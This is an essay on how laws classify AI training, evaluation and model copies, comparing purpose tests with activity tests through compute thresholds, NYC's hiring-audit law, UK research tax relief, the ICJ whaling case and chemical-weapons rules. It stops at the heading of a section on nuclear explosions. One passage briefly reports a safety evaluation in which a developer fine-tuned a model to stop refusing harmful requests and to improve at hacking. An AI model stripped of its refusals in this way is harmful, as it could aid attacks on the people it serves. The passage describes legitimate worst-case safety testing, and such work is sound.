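# Purpose tests and activity tests in the regulation of AI training, evaluation and model copies

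## Two ways to classify a training run, a test or a copy

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build large AI models, and each new law has to define which activities it covers. Some provisions use a purpose test, a legal rule that depends on what an activity or product is for. An exemption for scientific research is one example. Others use an activity test, a legal rule that depends on what someone physically does, whatever the reason. Such a test might depend on how many arithmetic operations a company used to build a model, or whether it put the model on the market.

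The choice between a purpose test and an activity test matters because the same computation can serve purposes that the law treats very differently, and no one can tell from the arithmetic alone why it was run.

### What happens inside the computers

The models these laws target consist of a program and a very long list of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A training run is any computation that sets or changes weights. The largest kind, pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues,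 2026).

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would therefore pass 10^25 operations in their sixth week. Above that count, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of distinct tasks) poses systemic risk, so the presumption can apply without reference to anyone's aims.

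Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, to improve it at some task or change how it behaves. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. The difference in amount used to be very large. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the pre-training compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that all the training after pre-training had grown to 10 to 20% of a model's total. A law that treats the two stages differently therefore has to define the boundary itself, by the amount of training or by its purpose.

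Evaluation means running a model to find out what it can or will do. In the simplest case, the weights don't change and the computation looks like ordinary use, except that someone grades the answers. But developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have carried out the request. So evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model before testing it, which means that an evaluation can include a training run. The law may require evaluations, as the AI Act does for models above its compute threshold, and it could also exempt the training done for them from duties that apply to other training.

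In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains abilities from the teacher without anyone copying the weights, so a rule about copies does not cover it. A rule that counts operations may not cover it either, because the student can reach a given level of ability with less training of its own. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a reduction of up to about tenfold.

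Copying a model's weights means copying a large file, which takes almost no computation and happens all the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains that a deployed model generates each text from a separate copy, and that these copies may sit on separate machines. A flat ban on "making a copy" would therefore cover the ordinary running of a chatbot. Legislators have used narrower rules. California's SB 1047, a bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "derivative". The AI Act regulates the steps that bring a system to users, rather than the file itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists these steps as making a system available, placing it on the market and putting it into service.

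### One fine-tuned model, four descriptions

Suppose a company copies the weights of a large model it has trained, fine-tunes the copy on cyber-security data, and keeps the result. It could describe this as a safety evaluation, academic research, product development or military work.

The example is realistic. OpenAI did something close to it as a safety exercise. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of gpt-oss, its model with downloadable weights, to stop refusing harmful requests, and trained it further on practice hacking exercises, to estimate how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. A research paper, *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025), compared three fine-tuning methods on a public set of security questions and answers and found that all three beat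 the unmodified model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) explains how the networking company Cisco turned Meta's Llama 3.1 into a product-like chat assistant that it hopes security professionals will use daily. An army that wanted to find flaws in an opponent's networks would want a model with much the same skills.

These projects did not run identical computations. They used different models and data, and only OpenAI's set out to strip away refusals. An inspector who could read the training data and settings would learn something, though perhaps not much, about what each team was after. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a security model trained on a mix of demonstrations that a software flaw is exploitable, repairs for flaws, and questions and answers, so the same dataset covers both attack and defence. The model scored 28.5 points above the Qwen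 3.5 model it started from. An evaluator who wants a worst-case estimate also has good reason to make the copy as capable as possible, which is what a product team or an army would want too. So it is fair to suppose, for the example, that the computation is the same under all four descriptions. The differences lie in the company's documents, its staff's intentions, and what happens to the copy next.

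### Three neighbours of the two tests

Under a purpose test, the four descriptions can lead to four legal results. Japan's copyright law uses such a test. *Language Models* (2023) reports that, since a 2018 amendment, the law has given developers broad leeway to train on protected works as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or sentiments they express. The AI Act's exemption for scientific research and development also uses a purpose test. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) proposes separating scientific from product-oriented work by the scale and purpose of the activity, two criteria it takes from the EU's chemicals regulation.

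The four descriptions don't matter under an activity test. The relevant facts are that the company copied the weights, used a certain number of operations for fine-tuning, and has not yet released anything.

Three other kinds of rule are easy to confuse with purpose and activity tests. A capability test depends on what the model can do, for instance how well it finds software vulnerabilities. An effect test depends on consequences, such as how many people use the model or what harm has followed. A size test depends on the company's headcount, revenue or spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a precedent for each from outside AI. For capability tests, the precedent is a US product-safety law that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, a property of the object. For effect tests, it is the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties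 on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For size tests, it is the US workplace rules that excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should generally focus on what AI systems do and the consequences, because companies could get around a rule based on technique by switching to another technique that causes the same harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on company size, and sketch a statute for firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The California report cautions against generic company measures such as headcount, which can miss a small firm with an influential model, as in its example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and can include a very large company in another industry that is only trying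 AI out.

The tests also differ in when they yield an answer, a point the California report makes about thresholds in general. Applied to the fine-tuned copy, they come out like this:

| Test | What one has to know | When the answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the copy is for | Once the company has an aim, though the aim may change |
| Activity | Whether the company copied the weights, and how many operations the fine-tuning took | In estimate before the run, exactly at its end |
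| Capability | How well the copy finds and exploits flaws | After training, once somebody tests it |
| Effect | Who uses the copy, and with what results | After it goes into use |
| Size | What the company spends on AI | Before the project starts, from the accounts |

Purpose is the only row where the answer can change without any change to the model or the world around it. For example, a copy made for a safety test becomes a product in development when a manager decides to sell it.

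Statutes often mix the two tests. The AI Act's compute threshold measures an activity, but purpose affects what is counted. According to a recital (part of the explanatory preamble), the count includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. This phrase does not clearly settle whether fine-tuning for a safety evaluation counts, since the evaluators mean to raise the copy's abilities, but only to measure them.

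### Four things people mean by purpose

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, offered only as an illustration, mixes ideas in a different way. It covers activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models "with the express or foreseeable aim" of giving them broad, human-like abilities. Intent, express aims and foreseeable aims can differ, and a regulator would need different evidence for each.

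Stated purpose is the aim the developer declares in documents, marketing or a filing. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that the US registers of medical devices and pesticides, and the EU's registers of clinical trials and chemicals, all require a statement of intended use, and proposes the same for AI models. It concedes that uses are hard to define for AI, but suggests that a basic description, such as that the model generates text in response to prompts, would still be useful. That may be true, but the description would fit the fine-tuned copy under all four accounts of it.

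Actual intent is what the people in charge really want, and people in the same company may want different things. The safety team may approve a run to get a test result, while the head of sales approves the same run to get something to sell. Because courts and inspectors cannot observe intent directly, they work with objective purpose, the aim they infer from design, scale and conduct, whatever the developer declared.

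Knowing a copy's likely use is different from intending that use. Suppose the safety team does not want its copy used in a product but has read the product team's emails asking for it. The team would be liable under a rule that covers knowledge of a likely use, but not under one that penalises only intent.

Reasonable foreseeability depends on what a careful developer would have expected, regardless of the particular company's state of mind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses how this might work in US negligence cases, where courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable. A court might treat a large amount of training compute as one sign that serious harm, or an attempt to steal the weights, was foreseeable. If that is right, a foreseeability rule can rest largely on physical facts and will work much like an activity test in practice.

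That makes foreseeability attractive to anyone who doubts that intent can be proved. But a general-purpose model has so many foreseeable uses, good and bad, that a rule triggered by any foreseeable misuse would cover the academic's copy as well as the army's. It would no longer distinguish between the four cases, which was the reason for having a purpose test.

### Applying a rule and enforcing it

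A rule can be applied if it produces an answer given the true facts, and it can be enforced if somebody can find out that an answer was false. People arguing about purpose tests often confuse these two conditions, but a rule can meet one without meeting the other.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-documented case in AI. It requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to publish a yearly audit for race and gender bias. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which in practice depends on how much weight the employer gives its score. Employers can decide this for themselves, and two with identical software can truthfully give different answers.

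Outsiders cannot easily check whether an employer is complying with the law. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The city agency had no power to look for violations and had to rely on complaints, but job-seekers were unlikely to know whether a covered tool had scored them. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI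 hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The New York rule concerned how employers used software rather than why they had it, but a purpose test for AI training has the same weakness if the company classifies its own runs. The staff who ran the fine-tuning know whether it was a safety evaluation, while an outsider has only their word and whatever files and later conduct come to light.

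The opposite failure is also possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that the US administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is accurate, the government can enforce its decisions, but developers have no rule they can apply to their own models beforehand.

Activity tests are harder to apply than their reputation for precision suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether computation counts when one model uses it to write training data for another, and whether repeated operations count twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. One might also ask whether the count for the fine-tuned copy begins with the original's pre-training or with the first step of fine-tuning. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that such questions have too many possible answers, and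 that different states may choose different ones.

Once a law has settled those questions, though, an outsider can check compute use. Heim and Koessler argue that a firm renting out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. The check is weaker when a company owns its chips, because nobody else holds the usage records, so the California report warns that verifying training compute may require the ability to monitor the developer's machines.

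## Why a stated purpose is hard to check

Because an outsider usually has to start from the company's word, critics of purpose tests can build an argument on four premises:

1. The same computation serves many purposes.
2. The developer knows its purpose better than any regulator does.
3. The purpose can change after the run, while the weights remain.
4. If the law exempts one label, everyone has a reason to claim it.

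One argument against purpose tests is that they fail against the companies that most need regulating, because a dishonest company that is building a product will call the work research. The legal duties then fall on companies that are honest about what they are building.

All four premises are roughly true, but the conclusion also assumes that a regulator has no evidence except the computation and the label. Whether that is true depends on the project's size and when the regulator looks.

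### Evidence outside the computation

The claim that one computation serves many purposes is most convincing for small runs, like the fine-tuned security model, which a few engineers can do without having to justify a large budget. Large projects leave more evidence of their purpose. A pre-training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks needs a budget, and whoever approves it will want to know what the company gets in return. If the company plans to release a product, its records probably include a launch date and a revenue forecast. A team that is really running a safety evaluation will have a list of things to measure, and perhaps a date for deleting the copy.

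A company can write documents to mislead an inspector, but this is harder when its employees need accurate versions to do their jobs. For example, a firm that left its sales forecast out of the official file would still have to give the forecast to its finance department. It would then have to keep two sets of plans and rely on everyone who had seen both to stay silent.

Honest documents may also show that a run had several purposes. How much this matters depends on the wording of the law. The AI Act exempts models developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so one credible product plan should be enough to rule out the exemption. If the exemption depended on the main purpose instead, an inspector would have to weigh the research plan against the product plan, which is much harder.

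### Who else knows the purpose

The developer knows more than the regulator. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, argues that the less the state knows about the danger of an act relative to the people who commit it, the stronger the case for stepping in late. Officials may not know how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, but they can penalise the owner once it has injured someone, because the injury is evidence. By the same reasoning, a regulator that can't tell research from product development might wait to see what the company does with the model.

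But a developer is made up of many people, and some of them may reveal its purpose. Shavell suggests paying larger rewards to people inside organisations who report violations, since they often have information that the state lacks. Rewards also attract false reports, so they work best where officials can check the claims. Someone who sues over a loss can usually show evidence of it, but a report of speeding may be impossible to verify. A report about a company's aims is more like the report of speeding, unless the informant provides emails or plans.

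Sometimes a company doesn't know what its own research is used for. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a study of how firms might get round the AI Act, describe "willful blindness" about research that leaks into commercial projects. The same team may do both kinds of work, and large organisations find it hard to trace where their data came from. A firm could therefore move work into its research division and avoid asking where the results go, without ever lying about its purpose.

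Criminal courts distinguish murder from accident every day without direct access to the defendant's mind, so intent can be established. Regulators have a harder task. A prosecutor usually starts from something that already looks wrong, such as a broken lock, and can spend months on one defendant. A training run looks ordinary, and a regulator with a thousand exemption claims on file can't investigate each one that thoroughly.

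### Before the harm or after it

These replies don't all help at the same time. Shavell sorts legal intervention into three stages, as *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) also did: before an act, after the act whether or not harm follows, and after harm. Refusing to let a nuclear plant operate is an example of the first. Fining a hotel for having no sprinklers is an example of the second, because the hotel pays even if there is never a fire. A lawsuit over fire damage is an example of the third.

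Budgets and project plans can help before the run, if the law lets the regulator ask for them, but the company may later abandon those plans. Staff reports are probably most useful between the run and the release, when an engineer might see the supposed research copy go to the product team. Regulators usually see emails and logs only in an investigation, which often doesn't start until harm has occurred.

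Criminal law also applies mostly after harm has occurred, with the important exception of attempts. Shavell argues that the law punishes attempts because many criminals have little money and escape arrest, so penalties for completed harm alone would deter too little. Even so, someone the police discover very early in an attempt may go unpunished.

Late evidence is good enough when money can repair the harm, as with an unpaid tax bill. It is much less useful if the company has published the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

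### A new purpose for the same weights

A company may train a model for honest research and only later decide to sell it. The model's research label was true on the day it was filed, so no inspection at that point would have found anything wrong. Yew and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which a firm uses the exemption while it gathers talent and patents, waits until it can easily afford to comply with regulation, and then gives up the exemption and commercialises the work.

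The law can respond by imposing duties when the use of a model changes. If the exemption ends when the company puts the model on the market, the company's earlier reasons don't matter much, because a sale is easy to see. Internal use is harder to see, so the problem of checking a stated purpose mostly remains.

Timing is also a problem, because a company can test a model shortly before release but can't go back and secure weights that a thief copied during the research phase, or easily reconstruct records that nobody kept. An exemption is safer if it waives only the duties that a company can perform later.

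### What happens when a research label pays

The UK's research and development tax reliefs offer a test of the premise that everyone has a reason to claim an exempt label, because a company that shows it has done research pays less tax or receives money. *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), a report by the national tax authority, HMRC, gives the results of a detailed inspection of a random sample of claims by small and medium-sized firms for 2021–22. Only 49% of the claims were fully compliant. In another 21%, the firm had done some research but claimed too much. The remaining 30% involved no qualifying research, and among hotels and caterers that share was 57%.

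Most of these firms were probably not lying. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the cases, and it also counts honest mistakes and carelessness as non-compliance. In its illustrative case, an adviser persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes is research, then takes £1,600 of the £4,000 relief in fees. The premise still holds, but for a less sinister reason than critics suggest. A valuable label attracts people who misunderstand it and advisers who profit from the misunderstanding.

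Where firms had spent over £1 million, 75% of claims were fully compliant, compared with 29% to 58% in the smaller spending bands. This is somewhat reassuring for AI, where regulators worry most about the largest developers.

The tax authority responded by increasing its staff for this work from about 100 to over 500. From August 2023 it required every claimant to supply supporting information, which about half had not been doing, and to name a company officer responsible for the claim. These requirements make the developer, who knows more than the authority, produce the evidence.

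The National Audit Office, the government's auditor, reports a revised estimate that error and fraud in these reliefs fell from 17.6% of the money in 2021–22 to 9.9% a year later. *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, by the accountancy firm Azets, gives the tax authority's later estimates as 6.4% for 2023–24 and about 5.3% for each of the next two years. The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on the 2025–26 accounts, partly because of this fraud and error.

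An AI regulator would have far fewer claims to examine than the 84,300 in that year's small-firm scheme. But the tax authority uses invoices and project records to check money that a firm has already spent, while an AI regulator would often have to judge what a company is going to do.

### Auditing a thousand claims

False claims might also be rare, which creates a different difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that developers file 1,000 claims for a research exemption and 20 are false. The regulator audits all 1,000, catching 80% of the false claims but wrongly flagging 10% of the honest ones.

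| | False claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Passed | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged claims are false, about 14%. Honest claims far outnumber false ones, so the audit's small error rate on honest claims produces more flags than its high detection rate on false ones. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, roughly the rate of non-compliance in the UK sample, the same audit would flag 450 claims, of which 400, or 89%, would be false.

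The UK figures fit this pattern. In 2023–24 the tax authority checked 17% of claims, choosing them by risk, and 77% of the checks led to a correction. The comparison is rough, since a correction may only mean that a firm that did real research claimed too much.

In the 14% case, a regulator could audit the 114 flagged claims again. If the second audit had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 23 claims would still be flagged, of which 13 would be false. Independence is a big assumption, though, because untidy records that led the first auditor to flag an honest laboratory will probably mislead the second.

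### When a false label stops paying

An audit can be a poor guide to who is lying and still deter people from lying. Suppose a firm gains 50 million euros from a false label and faces a fine of 300 million if the regulator catches it. If the firm cares only about the average result, it will lie unless the chance of being caught exceeds 50/300, or one in six. If it also had to hand back its gain, a chance above one in seven would be enough to deter it.

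Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace this kind of calculation back to Jeremy Bentham in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory. A regulator that is less likely to detect a violation needs a higher fine to deter it. If it caught only one false label in twenty, it would need a fine of a billion euros to deter this firm.

Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. It is obvious why missing the guilty does. Fining the honest does too, because a firm that may have to pay either way has less reason to tell the truth. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a false label pays if

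gain > (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) × chance of an audit × fine.

With the error rates from the audit example, the bracket comes to 0.7. The regulator would have to audit about 24% of claims, rather than 17%, to deter the firm. If it cleared every honest firm on a second look before imposing any fine, 21% would be enough. Auditing all 1,000 claims would give each liar an 80% chance of being detected, far more than is needed for deterrence. But mistaken penalties would fall on the 98 honest claimants, and Polinsky and Shavell note that such penalties discourage people from taking part in useful activities at all.

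Fines also deter only people who have enough to lose. Shavell gives the example of an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and brings the person who commits it a benefit of 50. If the law waits for harm, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself can deter anyone who has 50 to lose. A small laboratory with a dangerous model is much like a person with few assets, since it could never pay for a disaster. This is one reason to make developers declare a purpose, even if the declaration is hard to check. The regulator can punish a false declaration without waiting for harm.

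A declaration also lets a company change its mind openly. Kaplow and Shavell use a formal model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* to show that self-reporting schemes save enforcement resources, because nobody has to detect the offenders who come forward. To continue the illustration, a firm with a 20% chance of paying 300 million loses 60 million on average. If the law charged 55 million to a firm that came forward, confessing would be cheaper than hiding but would still cost the firm more than the 50 million it had gained.

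### Keeping to the letter of the law

This arithmetic concerns firms that break the law, but Yew and colleagues worry more about firms that comply with the letter of a law while acting against its intent. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, when it makes economic sense for the firm. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost as much as 400,000 euros for some systems, while its penalties reach 35 million euros or 7% of global revenue. On those figures, a chance of just over 1% of being fined 35 million euros would make lying unprofitable if the firm saved only the compliance costs. Such a firm does better to look for a lawful way out, and if it finds one, it can't be fined however closely the regulator watches.

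One of Yew and colleagues' examples from outside AI is Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. Claiming a research purpose doesn't always work, however. American defendants in patent cases have argued that they used an invention only for experiments, and have lost where the work served to raise revenue. People also try to get around rules about technique. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that fell outside the definition. A developer could likewise stay below a compute threshold by distilling a small model from a large one.

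There is still little evidence that AI firms do this. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of it under the AI Act, which courts had not yet interpreted, and they rely mostly on precedents. They propose adding criteria to exemptions to keep them close to their original aim. Some scholars, for instance, read the research exemption as requiring publication. An explicit duty to publish would partly replace a question about a firm's aims with one about its conduct, which is easier to answer. But a firm could still publish results that only it had the hardware or engineers to use.

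### What each kind of rule costs

A legislator who doubts purpose tests still has to do the work of writing an alternative. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is settled. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is settled before anyone acts, while the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is settled afterwards, when a court or an official applies it. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, because each driver, and then each court, has to work out the answer again.

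Most activity tests are rules, and most purpose tests are closer to standards. Shavell's work on sanctions adds the option of penalising harm while placing few requirements on conduct.

| | Activity test, fixed in advance | Purpose test, judged case by case | Penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write | Expensive: the regulator must choose a measure and keep it up to date | Cheap: the law names the purpose | Cheap: nobody has to list the dangerous acts |
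| To follow | Cheap once the counting method is clear | Expensive: the company needs records, and advice on how officials will read them | Expensive: the company must estimate its own risks |
| To enforce | Cheap where someone else holds usage records | Expensive: officials must investigate each doubtful claim | Cheap per risky act, since most do no harm, but useless against a firm that can't pay |

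Polinsky and Shavell point out that fault-based liability requires more information than strict liability, because the authority must decide what good conduct would have been and whether the defendant met that standard. A purpose test puts a similar burden on the regulator. People who can't predict the regulator's decision may also take excessive precautions, so a university laboratory might drop a legitimate project rather than risk a dispute over its label.

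Kaplow argues that a rule is worth the effort of writing if it will govern a great deal of similar conduct, while a standard is better for rare and varied cases. Very large training runs are few, and each has its own plans and contracts, so a regulator could perhaps examine their purposes one at a time. This would be impractical for the thousands of small fine-tuning projects at universities and start-ups.

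Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex the law is, which leaves room for a purpose test that works more like a rule, with its content set in advance. The UK tax authority moved in that direction in October 2023, when it published guidelines to help firms work out which projects count as research. Such guidance saves honest claimants much guesswork, but it also shows firms with other aims how to describe their projects so that they qualify.

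## How courts and inspectors infer purpose in other fields

Japan described its whaling in the Antarctic as scientific research, and Australia disputed this. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, had to test Japan's description against the evidence. Officials and judges have faced similar questions about poisonous chemicals, medical products and university laboratories. For nuclear explosions, governments eventually dropped the purpose test and banned the activity itself.

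### Killing whales for research

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the treaty's other limits do not apply to those whales. In 1982 the treaty's governing body, the International Whaling Commission, voted to suspend commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to kill 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Sales of the meat helped to pay for the research.

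Australia sued in 2010. Japan argued at first that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the permit's purpose, and that the Court should intervene only if the decision was arbitrary or in bad faith. The judges wrote that a permit's purpose "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and they expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision. By the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

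The Court then applied a two-step test, first asking whether JARPA II involved scientific research at all. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and clear, achievable objectives, but the judges thought these described good research rather than the meaning of the treaty. They declined to define research, and JARPA II easily met this requirement. The second step was harder for Japan because the killing also had to be *for* that research. To decide this, the Court considered whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

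The Court judged purpose objectively. It took Japan's stated aims as given and considered whether they could explain what Japan did, not whether they were worthwhile or what officials privately wanted. Australia had quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the goal was to keep whaling going in some form. The Court held that such motives did not disqualify a programme, but that the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Similarly, Japan could sell the meat but could not kill extra whales to raise money.

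### Targets, catches and papers

Japan had roughly doubled its minke target from the first programme to the second, although the two had much the same subjects, aims and methods. It had also launched the second before the Commission's scientists finished reviewing the first. The targets for the other two species, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, were too low by Japan's own calculations to answer at least one of the central research questions. The Court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

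The actual catches made the targets harder to defend:

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, 551 in 2007–08, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan attributed the shortfalls to three causes: its main ship could not haul the larger whales aboard, the Commission's chair had asked it to spare humpbacks, and activists had sabotaged the fleet. The judges accepted that some of this was plausible, but Japan had never revised its aims or targets to fit the smaller catches. It also told the Court that fewer minke whales could still produce useful results if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy. This weakened its case for the target of 850 minke whales, since it meant that Japan might never have needed that many.

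JARPA II also produced few scientific results. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan pointed to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales in total and did not address the programme's stated objectives. The judges noted that the programme had no end date and cooperated little with other research institutions.

By twelve votes to four, the Court ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. It did not find that the whaling was commercial. The judges read the treaty as covering all whaling outside the research exemption, apart from subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, so they did not need to identify the programme's real purpose. This made their task much easier, because one can show that a stated aim doesn't explain someone's conduct without showing which other aim does.

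Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought that the majority had reversed the burden of proof. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his opinion, he believed that judges should presume a state acts in good faith, and that Australia should have had to prove otherwise with conclusive evidence. He also argued that judges were not qualified to assess a research design. That objection has some force, but much of the damaging evidence came from comparing Japan's own figures with each other, which takes less expertise than designing a whale survey. The burden of proof probably did affect the result. The majority found that the evidence did not establish that the programme was reasonable, so gaps in Japan's explanation counted against Japan.

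### What Japan did after losing

Japan's foreign ministry promised to abide by the ruling, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that Japan stopped killing whales on its Antarctic expedition for only one year.

Japan then proposed a new programme. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)* explains that the institute, which had also held the JARPA II permits, designed it around the Court's criticisms. The programme would study non-lethal methods, calculate its targets more transparently, plan for shortfalls, publish more and work with other researchers. It would end after 12 years, and its target was 333 minke whales a year.

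The Conversation's *Killing whales for science* reports that in 2015 the Commission's expert panel found that Japan's better-documented proposal still contained too little information for a full review, and that Japan had not demonstrated a need to kill whales for these aims. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) reports that a few months later the Commission's wider scientific committee agreed that Japan had made substantial progress on several of the panel's recommendations.

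Japan went ahead, and its ships caught 333 whales in each of the next four seasons. The fleet was now meeting its target, but it was killing more than three times as many whales as in 2012–13. The catch of 333 matches the figure that Yew and colleagues give for Japan's abuse of the exemption, so their example seems to be the programme that Japan designed to satisfy the Court.

Australia could not easily go back to the Court, because in October 2015 the Government of Japan (2015) filed a new declaration that excluded disputes about "living resources of the sea" from the Court's jurisdiction over Japan. The foreign ministry said that procedures under the UN's law of the sea convention, which involve scientific experts, were more suitable.

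Japan left the Commission in 2019. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) announced that Japan would resume commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019, end its two lethal research programmes and continue research by non-lethal methods. The timing supports Australia's suspicion that the research had kept the industry going, but it isn't conclusive, because Japan had openly said that the research would prepare for commercial whaling. The Court ended one programme and forced Japan to justify the next one better, but the Antarctic catch ended because Japan decided to hunt elsewhere.

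### Types and quantities of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, centres on a purpose test. Many poisonous chemicals have ordinary uses, so a complete ban on them would close much of the chemical industry. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, defines every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement or protection against chemical attack. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

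Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that prohibition is the treaty's default, and that the drafters wanted to cover future chemicals as well as known ones.

The condition about types and quantities makes the test easier to apply. India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) distinguishes the intent behind a chemical from this additional, objective element in its *Fundamental Provisions*. A few milligrams of a deadly toxin would fit a cancer laboratory's experiments, but no plausible set of experiments would explain several kilograms, and an inspector could conclude this without reading anyone's emails. Pakistan's law implementing the treaty, reproduced by the human-rights organisation Derechos, makes types and quantities relevant to deciding whether someone intends a permitted purpose.

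Besides this test, the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* makes clear that the lists do not define chemical weapons, so a chemical missing from all three can still be illegal. For the most dangerous list, the treaty adds a limit that applies whatever the purpose. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that countries may transfer these chemicals to each other only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in justifiable types and quantities, and that the total may not exceed one tonne.

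A nerve agent attack in England in 2018 showed the difference between the treaty's purpose test and its lists of chemicals. The attackers used a novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on any of the lists. The attack was still illegal, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose, but no country had been obliged to declare novichoks as listed chemicals. The member states added them in November 2019, which Costanzi Research notes placed them under the treaty's strictest rules on declaration and verification. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) examines whether the amendment solved the underlying compliance problems or only masked them for a time. A government that secretly makes a nerve agent is unlikely to declare it just because it has been listed.

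Purpose is easiest to establish after someone has used a chemical. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical used to treat water, so an inspector who found the same cylinders in a warehouse could have inferred very little about their purpose.

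### From peaceful explosions to a ban

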